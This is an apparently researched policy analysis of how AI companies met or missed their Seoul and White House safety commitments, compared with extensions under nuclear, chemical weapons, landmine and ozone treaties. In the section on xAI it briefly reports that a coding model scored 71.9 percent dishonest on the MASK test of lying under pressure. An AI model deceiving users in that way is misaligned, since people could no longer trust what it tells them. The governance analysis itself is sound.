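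These results group companies that were late with companies whose frameworks were poor. The ten that fell short include Mistral, for which METR lists no framework, and Meta, which had published one. Six of the original sixteen have no framework on METR's list (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), matching the number of F grades. If these are the same six, the other four of the ten had published something incomplete. The grades also depend on a reviewer's judgement of how vague a threshold can be before it no longer counts as one.

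METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks is less demanding, because it records only whether an element is present. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The Seoul text calls for all three, but only six companies have them all: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework has none. Meta passes this check but failed the Midas Project's, so the number of companies counted as fully compliant depends on how strict the reviewer is.

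A company can also publish on time but make its commitments conditional. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta limited some of its security measures to what is "commercially practicable".

Pressure over a missed deadline might lead Mistral to publish a document, but it would not improve Cohere's weak one. If a scheme is meant to produce usable thresholds, its rules have to specify in advance what a threshold must contain.

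### xAI's two missed dates

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, missed the Seoul date and then one that it had set for itself. On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) released a document that it labelled a draft. The draft was to apply only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on the versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that people were already using. xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI (2025) repeated the same words, and counting from that copy would move the date to 20 May.

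xAI's new date resembled an extension, but nobody else had agreed to it or could hold the company to it. Both possible dates in May passed without the update. In July, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company had launched a new model without publishing an account of its safety tests.

xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August. That was 102 days after 10 May and 191 days after the Seoul deadline. The framework had two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

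AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that three months had become six, and complained that the new version dropped the draft's thresholds for test results. The second complaint goes too far, given the two conditions, but xAI set no limits for the four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills that it listed, and said only that it planned to add more thresholds.

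A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty score of 71.9 percent on MASK. Gallagher reports that xAI thought the limit did not apply to a coding model, but objects that loss of control may be a greater risk when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit.

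xAI therefore counts as having met its duty to publish a framework late, and it arguably broke one of the framework's conditions within days. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute nevertheless recorded the framework as "substantially implemented", relying on xAI's own survey answers. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the following month, called the framework a meaningful step but found it limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. By July 2026, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade.

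### What ended xAI's delay

In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states near the top that its framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it. xAI had published the finished framework almost six weeks before the governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, so the act could not have compelled it to do so. The act may still have played some part, since a pending bill can influence a company.

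European law fits the dates better. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, eighteen days before xAI published. But penalties were still a year away, and xAI mentioned no law when it introduced the August framework or described its scope. Public criticism may also have prompted xAI to publish. The Midas Project had named the company in February, METR's list showed its framework as a draft, and the launch of Grok 4 drew attention to its missing safety reports a month before the framework appeared. Or xAI may simply have finished the work. When it promised an update in the draft, it gave no reason for the delay, so we cannot identify the cause by checking whether it acted once a stated obstacle was gone.

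The law's influence is much easier to see in the revisions. The December version came two days before California's act took effect. In August xAI had defined a catastrophic event as one causing more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the act's definition, which uses the same $1 billion figure but sets the casualty threshold at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured. xAI did not change its two numerical conditions for release.

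xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU could begin to penalise providers. This one borrows terms from the EU's code of practice and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its section on when xAI will accept a risk contains neither of the earlier numerical limits, an example of a company rewriting a framework it had already published.

The dates support, at most, the claim that legal deadlines prompted xAI to revise its framework. It remains uncertain why xAI published the first finished version, and a combination of pressures is at least as plausible as any single cause.

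### Promises without a date

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 allow a rough comparison because they had no deadline. Fifteen companies joined that year, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments immediately.

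In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Two of the researchers independently judged every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 75.6 percent of these, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

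The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure fits its other results, because three companies scored two of the three available points and the remaining two can have scored at most one each, which gives an average of about 17 percent across all sixteen. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34.4 percent and eight companies scored zero.

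A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company could have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting. At Seoul, companies committed to publishing their frameworks, so a missing framework is much stronger evidence of non-compliance.

The percentages for the two schemes therefore measure different things, but the shares of companies that met a single requirement are more comparable. On average, 8.5 of the sixteen White House companies satisfied each indicator, while ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories published a framework. The Seoul scheme, which had a deadline, did slightly better, but the choice of duty could easily account for the difference. All sixteen White House companies reported their models' capabilities, which the market rewards, while only two shared non-public information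 with the government in a way that satisfied the researchers. How much a duty demands appears to matter more than whether it has a deadline, which is consistent with the argument about the depth of cooperation.

Ten companies signed both sets of commitments. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored at least 66.7 percent on the White House commitments and published a Seoul framework. The other four scored lower. Of these, Cohere and Nvidia published frameworks, but IBM and Inflection did not. Much of the Seoul record was thus predictable from how companies had behaved under the White House commitments, which had no deadline.

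More time does not seem to explain the differences in scores either. The seven companies that joined the White House scheme in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the researchers scored them, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. Apple, which scored lowest, had only about five months.

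A date clearly gives outsiders a point after which they can say that a company is late. Apple's promise to the White House has no such point. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment about six months after making it, which would create one.

The G7's Hiroshima Process has taken a step in that direction. Its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI contains eleven commitments, though Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed it as they signed the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for organisations to report on how they apply the code. The first reports were due on 15 April, and twenty organisations submitted one. Participation is voluntary, so a company that never reports has missed no deadline. Regular rounds would at least show when a company has stopped reporting, whereas the Seoul commitments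 set only one deadline.

### Safeguards agreements that were decades late

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, shows how long a duty can remain unmet when its deadline passes without a decision. Article III.4 requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that the agency can verify that the member's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The original members had 180 days to begin negotiations, and later ones had to begin by the day they joined. The agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. The article specifies no penalty for missing these deadlines and no procedure for extending them.

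Forty years later, at the 2010 NPT review conference, eighteen members still had no agreement in force. The conference urged them to conclude one but set no new deadline. By the end of 2023, the number had fallen to four.

Most of the late states had little or no nuclear material, so the delay posed little risk, and their governments had few officials to spare for a treaty that barely affected them. The IAEA made compliance easier for such states with a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual inspection procedures. It also kept contacting them and offered legal help. This fits the view that much non-compliance comes from limited capacity and low priority, and suggests that patient assistance can end even a very long delay.

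North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had until the middle of 1987 to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It received another eighteen months because the IAEA had sent it the wrong form of agreement, and it missed that deadline too. Its agreement entered into force only in April 1992, after the United States had moved to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea and the two countries had cancelled that year's joint military exercise. In the meantime, North Korea had been running a reactor at Yongbyon without inspection. When inspectors arrived, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

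The number of late parties is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A Seoul signatory with no model near the frontier is like a state with no reactor, and its missing framework may matter little for now. Mistral fits that description less well, since the Future of Life Institute describes it as Europe's top AI company and ranked it last for safety in 2026. An AI company's position can also change faster than a state's, because training a new model takes much less time than building a reactor.

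Late companies can get help. METR has written example frameworks, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers to assist companies that want to write their own. Lack of expertise is therefore a weak excuse for a signatory that has published nothing. But METR has no mandate from the governments that announced the commitments, and a company can ignore its offer without having to explain why.

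## Extensions granted by treaty members in chemical weapons and landmine law

Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Convention, a member that needs more time must ask the other members, who decide whether to grant it. Both treaties gave members ten years, the first to destroy their chemical weapons and the second to clear their mined areas. The chemical weapons treaty allows at most five extra years, while the landmine treaty sets no final date, so its members can extend the same deadline repeatedly.

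### Five extra years at most

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Article IV(6) gave members two years to begin destroying their weapons and ten years to finish, so the initial deadline for finishing was 29 April 2007. Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, which appears in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, divides the destruction of the most dangerous weapons, such as those filled with sarin or mustard gas, into four phases. A member had to destroy 1 percent of its stock of these weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and everything within ten.

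A member can ask for more time to meet an intermediate target, but this does not change the ten-year deadline. To extend that deadline, the member must submit a separate request under paragraph 24 at least a year in advance, with the reasons for the delay and a detailed plan for the remaining work. Under paragraph 26, the treaty's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation and the conference of all the members decides. Any extension must be "the minimum necessary", and no deadline may fall more than fifteen years after the treaty took effect, which made 29 April 2012 the final date. During an extension, the member must report on its progress every 90 days.

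Six states with declared stocks had the 2007 deadline, and all of them missed it. (Iraq and Syria joined later, under separate rules.)

| State | Declared stock, in tons | Deadline after extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | Did not ask | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | About 2,000 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400 | 2010, later 29 April 2012 | After the final date |
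| Russia | About 40,000 | 29 April 2012 | 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 | 29 April 2012 | July 2023 |

Most of these figures come from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Other accounts put the American stock at about 30,000 tons, partly because some use the smaller American ton.

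Two days before the deadline, Albania told the council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It never asked for an extension, so according to the article it was technically in violation. Its delay, the shortest of the six, was therefore a breach from the first day, while the American and Russian delays were lawful for their first five years.

In December 2006 the members granted the American and Russian requests, giving both states the full five years, although few people expected that to be enough. The United States had written in its request that "at this time we do not expect to be able to meet" the 2012 date, and had suggested that the council consider what to do closer to the time. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended* reported that American officials expected to finish in 2023. Russia had destroyed less than 3 percent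 of its stock by April 2006.

The rule that an extension must be the minimum necessary made no difference here, because both states needed more time than the treaty allowed. The members did attach the condition that, from 2008, council members would visit every destruction facility in the two countries at least once to judge whether the 2012 date was realistic.

The delay was already apparent from the intermediate targets. In its request, the U.S. government reported meeting the 1 and 20 percent targets early, but the members had moved its 45 percent target to 31 December 2007, eight months after the whole stock was supposed to be destroyed. The ten-year deadline still formally applied, but nobody could have relied on it for planning any longer.

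### What held up the work

Russia's main problem was money. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* gives Russia's stock as 39,967 tonnes of chemical agent in seven storage sites. Russian officials said they could not finish on schedule without foreign help. Germany and other countries contributed, as did the United States through its Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states dispose of weapons. In 2002 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider project that included chemical weapons destruction.

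Russia had destroyed nearly half of its chemical weapons by the end of 2010 and 60 percent a year later. The work sped up once Russia had destruction plants and funds, which fits Chayes and Chayes's view that much non-compliance results from a lack of capacity.

The United States began destroying its chemical weapons in 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. In 2006 it expected to spend more than $32 billion on the work, according to an American statement carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Fires, unexpected heavy-metal contamination and local residents' concerns about the safety of burning nerve agents slowed the destruction, and Congress required the military to develop alternatives to incineration.

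The Senate foresaw this conflict when it approved the treaty in 1997, and told the president to consult Congress about requesting an extension if a safer method would take longer than the treaty allowed. The United States was therefore partly unable to meet the deadline and partly unwilling to use the fastest method. The treaty somewhat supports that choice, because it also requires members to put human safety and the environment first.

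The United States destroyed its chemical weapons faster during the extension than before it. It destroyed roughly 10,000 of its original 28,000 metric tons in the sixteen years before the extension began at the end of 2006, and roughly 15,000 in the next five years, which left about 3,000 at the end of 2011. New plants probably account for most of the increase, but nothing in these figures suggests that the extra time encouraged delay.

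The United States took more than eleven years to destroy the last tenth of its chemical weapons stockpile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* reports that the army had finished at seven of its nine sites by 2012. Destruction at the other two began after the final date, in March 2015 at Pueblo in Colorado and in June 2019 at Blue Grass in Kentucky. Destruction at Blue Grass took only four years, so most of the delay there came from choosing, designing and building a plant.

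Limited funding was also one cause of the slow progress at these two sites, according to the Arms Control Association, and a government as rich as the American one has some control over funding.

### When the final date could not be met

By the end of 2011, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 51,505 tonnes, or 72 percent of all declared chemical weapons. Libya, like the United States and Russia, would now finish late. A heating unit at its disposal station broke down in February 2011, and civil war and United Nations sanctions then kept the country from importing parts.

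The members could have amended the treaty, though American officials had played down that option in 2006. They could also have used Article XII, which lets them suspend a violator's rights and take serious cases to the United Nations, but the Executive Council did not think this was workable. On 1 December 2011, five months before the final date, the conference of members instead used its general power to oversee the treaty.

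OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the decision they adopted, confirms that no further extension was possible. It then sets out what a state had to do if it missed the date:

- finish "in the shortest time possible" and continue to pay for the work
- submit a plan with its own completion date and the amounts it would destroy each year
- report on progress, and on any steps to speed it up, at every regular council session and every annual conference
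- invite a delegation to see its facilities and meet officials, every two years for each country

The OPCW's director-general also had to report at each of these meetings, based on inspectors' findings, so the states' own accounts were never the only ones available. The conference had to review progress every year.

The 2011 decision did not legally extend the deadline, so no new deadline replaced the old one when it passed. Under paragraph 26, members approve a new deadline, and a state that meets it complies with the treaty. Under the 2011 decision, the states chose their own dates (December 2015 for Russia, December 2016 for Libya and September 2023 for the United States), and the council only "considered and noted" each plan.

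*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls the result an informal noncompliance procedure. Several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, have formal versions, under which a state in difficulty can report itself and the other members help it return to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not write a formal procedure. The article's author, who took part in the last stage of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of one and suggests that the negotiators may have thought the extension rules would be enough.

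The members also avoided calling anyone a violator, and their decision attributes the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states to destroy their weapons. The OPCW's director-general told the conference that nobody negotiating the treaty had anticipated the American and Russian difficulties. CBW Events, which follows meetings on chemical and biological weapons, reported that most governments blamed technical and economic problems rather than a lack of political will.

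Iran objected and wanted the members to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a very short limit for the remaining work. Its complaint about the open-ended timetable was fair, because "the shortest time possible" set no deadline and each state decided for itself what was possible.

Koplow (2012), in *Train Wreck*, also criticises the outcome. He treats the American delay as a violation and argues that the lack of censure was bad even for the United States, which benefits in the long run when states comply strictly with arms control agreements. His argument concerns the example set for other treaties. How a penalty would have affected compliance with this treaty is less clear, because neither of the last two American plants was ready to destroy weapons in 2012. At most, a penalty might have persuaded Congress to spend more on them.

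One could argue that the United States broke no rule, because the treaty required it to put safety first. The 2014 article expresses doubt that this duty overrides the deadline, and notes that the United States did not rely on that duty in 2011.

Some accounts nevertheless describe the later American date as an extension. Rozei writes that the United States received "two five-year extensions", but these would have moved the deadline only to 2017. The confusion may come partly from the wording of the decisions. OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006) uses "final deadline" for the date by which the whole stock must be destroyed, although members could still change that date at the time.

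The distinction had little effect on the work, but it changed the American legal position. The United States spent eleven years in breach, which any other member could have cited against it. An extension to 2023 would have kept it in compliance throughout.

The arrangement's effect on speed is uncertain. Russia overran its own date of December 2015 by more than a year. The United States finished slightly ahead of its date, in the year its officials had predicted back in 2006. Neither the final date nor the reporting therefore seems to have brought completion forward. They may have prevented further delay, but there is no comparable programme without them to test this against.

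### Landmines and renewable extensions

The Mine Ban Convention took effect in March 1999. Article 5 requires each member to clear all anti-personnel mines in areas under its jurisdiction or control within ten years of the treaty taking effect for that member. A member that cannot meet this deadline may ask for up to ten more years. It must explain its progress so far, the money and equipment it has, the obstacles it faces and how the delay will affect people who live near the mines. A committee of members studies the request and may question the state. The members then decide whether to grant the extension by a majority of those present and voting.

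The member can request another extension when the new deadline approaches. It must report what it did during the previous extension, but the treaty does not limit the number of requests or the total length of the extensions.

Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5* lists 63 members that have reported mined areas. The list predates some recent extensions, so a few of the deadlines in it are out of date. Sorting its entries by outcome gives this picture:

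| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Finished by the first deadline | 18 |
| Finished later, with no extension listed | 3 |
| Finished later, after an extension | 10 |
| Unfinished, with an extended deadline | 30 |
| Unfinished, still in the first ten years | 2 |

Of the 61 states whose first deadline has passed, about 30 percent met it, 21 percent finished late and 49 percent have not finished. Seven of the ten that finished after an extension did so by the extended date. Of the thirty that have not finished, 27 have a deadline more than ten years after their first one. A single extension can last at most ten years, so states that do not finish early on normally receive more than one.

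How long states take to clear their mines depends partly on how much mined land they have, not just on effort. Bulgaria finished in October 1999, eight months after the landmine treaty took effect, which suggests that it had little land to clear. Bosnia and Herzegovina had the same first deadline and now has until March 2027.

### Cambodia's third extension and Eritrea's silence

Cambodia's first deadline for clearing its landmines was 1 January 2010. Treaty members extended it by ten years, then six, and most recently five, which moved it to the end of 2030, 21 years after the original date.

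Cambodia has cleared land throughout the delay, and each extension has been shorter than the one before, which suggests the delay will end. But Cambodia missed its 2025 target for becoming free of mines. It also fought with Thailand along their border that year, and Thailand accused it of laying new mines there, which Cambodia denies. The present outcome is "still extended", and it is too early to call it lasting deferral.

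A fourth extension request would be easier to judge if Cambodia reported the mined land it knew about in 2025 separately from land discovered or mined later. If the area known in 2025 shrinks at roughly the planned rate, Cambodia is doing the work and the task has grown, but if that area hardly changes, the added land does not explain the delay.

The members had little to gain from refusing Cambodia an extension. A refusal would have put the country in breach without clearing any land, and the treaty has no automatic penalty for a breach. If the argument about repeated extensions held here, Cambodia would have stopped trying to clear its mines. It has not, probably because much of the harm from delay falls on its own people.

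Eritrea let its latest listed deadline, 31 December 2024, pass without requesting an extension. The treaty sets no limit on extensions, so a state in difficulty can stay within the rules by requesting one. Eritrea instead left the other members without a plan, an explanation or a new date, much like the AI companies that never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

Albania did not ask for more time to destroy its chemical weapons, but it finished about three months after its deadline, so the lack of a request hardly mattered. For a long task, the information in a request may be more useful to the other members than their right to refuse it.

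### War, new mines and slow work

An extended deadline can conceal very different situations. Ukraine has until December 2033, and nobody can expect it to clear its land while a war is adding mines. Yemen, whose deadline is March 2028, has also been at war for much of its extension. In other countries, armed groups lay improvised mines, or people find old, unrecorded minefields. In these cases, the state may work as fast as it promised and still fall further behind.

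Britain's first deadline for clearing the mines left in the Falkland Islands by the 1982 war was March 2009. It finished in November 2020, more than eleven years late but more than three years before its extended deadline of March 2024. This is the clearest case of slow work among those that ended, because neither war nor a shortage of money explains the delay. The length of the extension evidently did not determine how fast Britain worked, since Britain did not use all of it.

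Argentina also has an extended deadline, March 2026 in the convention's list, for the mined land it reported in the same islands. It claims the islands but does not control them, and because of this sovereignty dispute its deadline continued to run after Britain had removed the mines.

These differences matter because an extension can weaken effort only where more effort would have produced a result. An extension could have tempted Britain to wait, but it gives Ukraine no such opportunity, and Argentina had nothing left to clear.

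Some members have left the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. None of the five is among the 63 states with mined areas, so none had a clearance deadline to meet. They wanted to be free to use mines again, so generous extensions could not have kept them in the treaty. Unlike an extension, withdrawal ends every duty under the treaty, sets no later date for compliance and needs no approval from the other members.

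### What difference the final date made

States have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, while half of the states that have reached their first deadline for clearing landmines are still clearing them. Three of the six states that were late in destroying their chemical weapons also missed the treaty's final date, so having a final date may not explain the difference.

If the landmine treaty had the same limit, fifteen years from the day it took effect for each member, 31 of 61 states would have missed it, again about half. By the dates in the convention's list, 28 of these states are still unfinished, and Chile, Mozambique and Britain finished after the limit would have passed. Some of these states might have worked faster under a limit, and six chemical weapons states are too few for a firm comparison. Still, nothing here suggests that a final date makes a difficult physical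 task much quicker.

The chemical weapons treaty's task is also easier in some ways. A declared stockpile has a known size, sits under guard at a few sites and can only shrink, and inspectors can count what is left. Mines are scattered over land that someone must first survey, often where fighting continues, and the total can grow.

Destroying abandoned chemical weapons more closely resembles mine clearance. Japan left chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and many must be found and dug up before they can be destroyed. The two countries obtained an extension to 29 April 2012 but did not fully meet it, according to the OPCW's director-general. The council had already endorsed their plan to continue the work. When the last declared stockpile was gone in 2023, the OPCW noted that abandoned and old chemical weapons still needed to be recovered and destroyed. The treaty's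 success is thus limited to declared stockpiles, whose size was fixed, which suggests that the nature of the work matters more than the final date.

The chemical weapons treaty set a final date, so its members could not permit a longer delay. Late states remained in breach, and the members had to decide openly how to respond. They began discussing this before the deadline and created a detailed system of plans, reports and visits. Under the landmine treaty, states also provide plans and reports through their extension requests, but a state that asks in time may remain in compliance for decades. A final date therefore seems to affect how members describe and supervise a long delay more than how long it lasts.

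The final deadline also carried a risk. If the members had treated missing it as an ordinary breach and imposed sanctions in 2012, they would have punished a state that had destroyed nine-tenths of its stock under inspection, but if they had done nothing, later parties would have learned that a final deadline means very little. The 2011 arrangement avoided both outcomes, but only because the members were willing to improvise and the late states were willing to cooperate.

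### Duties that need only a document or a test

A company can publish a safety framework without building a plant or waiting for a war to end. The reasons ten years was too short for the United States and Cambodia mostly don't apply, so the case for long or repeated extensions is much weaker. Missing a final deadline is also stronger evidence of reluctance than it is under the treaties, because a large company that hasn't written a policy after several years is more likely to be unwilling than unable.

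Percentage targets work poorly for AI safety frameworks, because nobody can verify that a framework is 45 percent finished. Members could instead ask each company for parts that outsiders can read, such as a list of the risks it will test for, then its thresholds, and then the complete document. Missing the first part would be an early warning, as the American delay in meeting the 45 percent target was.

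A duty to test models is closer to mine clearance in one respect, because the task grows with each new model and a company never finishes testing. A final date can set when testing must begin, or when a company must have tested the models it already offers. Each later model needs its own deadline before release.

Outside audits fall somewhere in between. If auditors are scarce, a first extension may be reasonable, provided the company shows what it has done to find an auditor.

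The supervision that made the chemical weapons delay tolerable would be harder for an AI scheme to copy. A scheme that adopted the reports but had no inspectors would have to rely on what a late company chose to disclose.

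## Longer transition periods for poorer or less prepared states

A differentiated grace period gives one group of parties more time than the rest because of a shared characteristic, usually poverty, and members do not have to apply for it individually. Cambodia had to request each of its extensions for clearing landmines, whereas a developing country that joined the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had ten extra years from the start without having to justify them.

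This spares governments with few officials much paperwork, but it also removes occasions for other members to ask about progress. Results have varied widely. Developing countries have mostly met their deadlines under the Montreal Protocol. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has granted its poorest members three extensions of the deadline for protecting intellectual property. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) let its members keep currency restrictions during a transition with no end date, and a few are still in that transition.

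### The ten-year delay in the ozone treaty

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let some developing countries put off the protocol's cuts for ten years. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, either when it joined or at some time before 1999.

In the meantime, the country had to keep its consumption below the same 0.3 kilograms per person. When its cuts began, it measured them against its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or against the cap, whichever was lower. A country of 50 million people that averaged 10 million kilograms a year in that period therefore started from 10 million, although the cap allowed 15 million. The rule still gave countries a reason to consume more during the baseline years, since a higher average meant looser limits later.

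Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Article 5 gave them ten years more than the schedule that members agreed in London in 1990, which ended consumption in 2000. Richer countries later moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996 but left the 2010 deadline in place, so the gap grew to fourteen years without anyone granting an extension.

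The members added more substances over the years and gave developing countries a later schedule for each.

| Substance | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End in 1996 | Freeze in 1999, end in 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide gas | End in 2005 | 20 percent cut in 2005, end in 2015 |
| HCFCs, which replaced CFCs | End in 2020 | Freeze in 2013, cuts in 2015, 2020 and 2025, end in 2030 |
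| HFCs, which replaced both but warm the climate | First cut in 2019, 85 percent cut by 2036 | Freeze in 2024 or 2028, 80 or 85 percent cut by 2045 or 2047 |

The schedules allow some use after the end dates. Developing countries may use an average of 2.5 percent of their HCFC baseline per year between 2030 and 2040, mainly to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. But each schedule also has early steps, which reveal whether a country is falling behind years before the last date.

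Countries appear to have met the 2010 deadline. After that date, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported from a committee meeting that trends suggested every member would comply, although the data were not yet in. By November 2026, it put the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. That figure measures the share of chemicals phased out, not the share of countries that complied, and a few large consumers account for much of it.

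The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing on the agreement that added HFCs to the treaty, found that almost all members had met their first targets. HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, a year before the first of these countries had to freeze them. The countries may have been preparing early, but most of them use 2020 to 2022 as their baseline years, so importers also had a reason to buy heavily until the end of 2022 and less afterwards.

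These figures come largely from governments' own reports. For one by-product, HFC-23, reported emissions do not match atmospheric measurements, and at their 2026 meeting the members agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis.

### What kept developing countries on schedule

The members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries with the cost of complying. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains that the fund pays the "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled substances. This makes compliance cheaper, so a country has less to gain from waiting for an extension.

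Article 5 recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this funding and on the transfer of technology. A country that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the support was inadequate may notify the secretariat. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members have met and decided what to do. The treaty therefore contains a conditional extension, and richer countries can prevent its use by providing enough funding.

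Donors have recently agreed to give the fund less. It had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over. Experts estimated that the fund needed $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat, so it will have about 41 to 58 percent of that amount. The secretariat nevertheless calls the support adequate.

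Funding has also been late before. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* reported that the pandemic delayed agreement on the 2021 to 2023 budget until July 2022. The new shortfall comes shortly before several deadlines. Developing countries that have not yet frozen HFCs must do so in 2028, those that have must make their first cut in 2029, and all of them must give up HCFCs in 2030. If several blame the funding and invoke Article 5, the longest successful grace period in this field could start to resemble the less successful ones.

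Staying outside the treaty was also unattractive. Article 4 restricts trade in the controlled substances between members and outsiders. According to the original text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), members could make an exception for imports from an outsider only if they found at a meeting that the country was "in full compliance" with Article 2, which sets the ordinary schedule without the ten-year delay. A developing country that stayed out would not have had the extra time given to those that joined, and would have had to cut as fast as a rich country to keep exporting these chemicals to members.

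In 1992 the members also adopted the treaty's non-compliance procedure and created an Implementation Committee to examine possible breaches. The committee has helped settle which states count as developing, and it checks requests to change a baseline. Without this check, a country could loosen every later limit by revising its baseline figures upwards. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise its HFC figures for the baseline years. The committee found Armenia's evidence insufficient and asked for more, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

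These rules operated together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Substitutes also turned out to be far cheaper than many people had predicted, which made the obligation less demanding than it had seemed in 1987. A treaty to phase out something with no substitute might have failed even with the same fund and trade rules.

### Methyl bromide and the rich countries that kept asking

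Substitutes for methyl bromide were slower to arrive. Farmers use the gas to kill pests in soil before planting, and it is also used on stored goods and buildings. The United States had planned to stop making it by 2001, but Congress moved the date to 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004), which was also the Montreal Protocol's date for richer countries.

Down To Earth (2004) reported that those countries then obtained exemptions for "critical uses", on the ground that the chemical had no economically viable substitute. Countries had to request these exemptions, unlike the delay under Article 5. The protocol's expert panel, TEAP, describes the procedure in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). A government nominates a use and an amount, and a committee of specialists checks whether a feasible alternative exists. The committee may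 recommend less than the government requested, and the protocol's members decide.

| Year | Critical-use exemptions approved, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2005 | About 16,000 |
| 2008 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 |
| 2015 | 745 |
| 2018 | 244 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

The rise in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and could seek exemptions too. The American government was still granting exemptions for 2016, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*. Canada sought exemptions for the longest time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed it 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry plants in 2025 and noted that it had committed not to apply for 2026. In June 2025 Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

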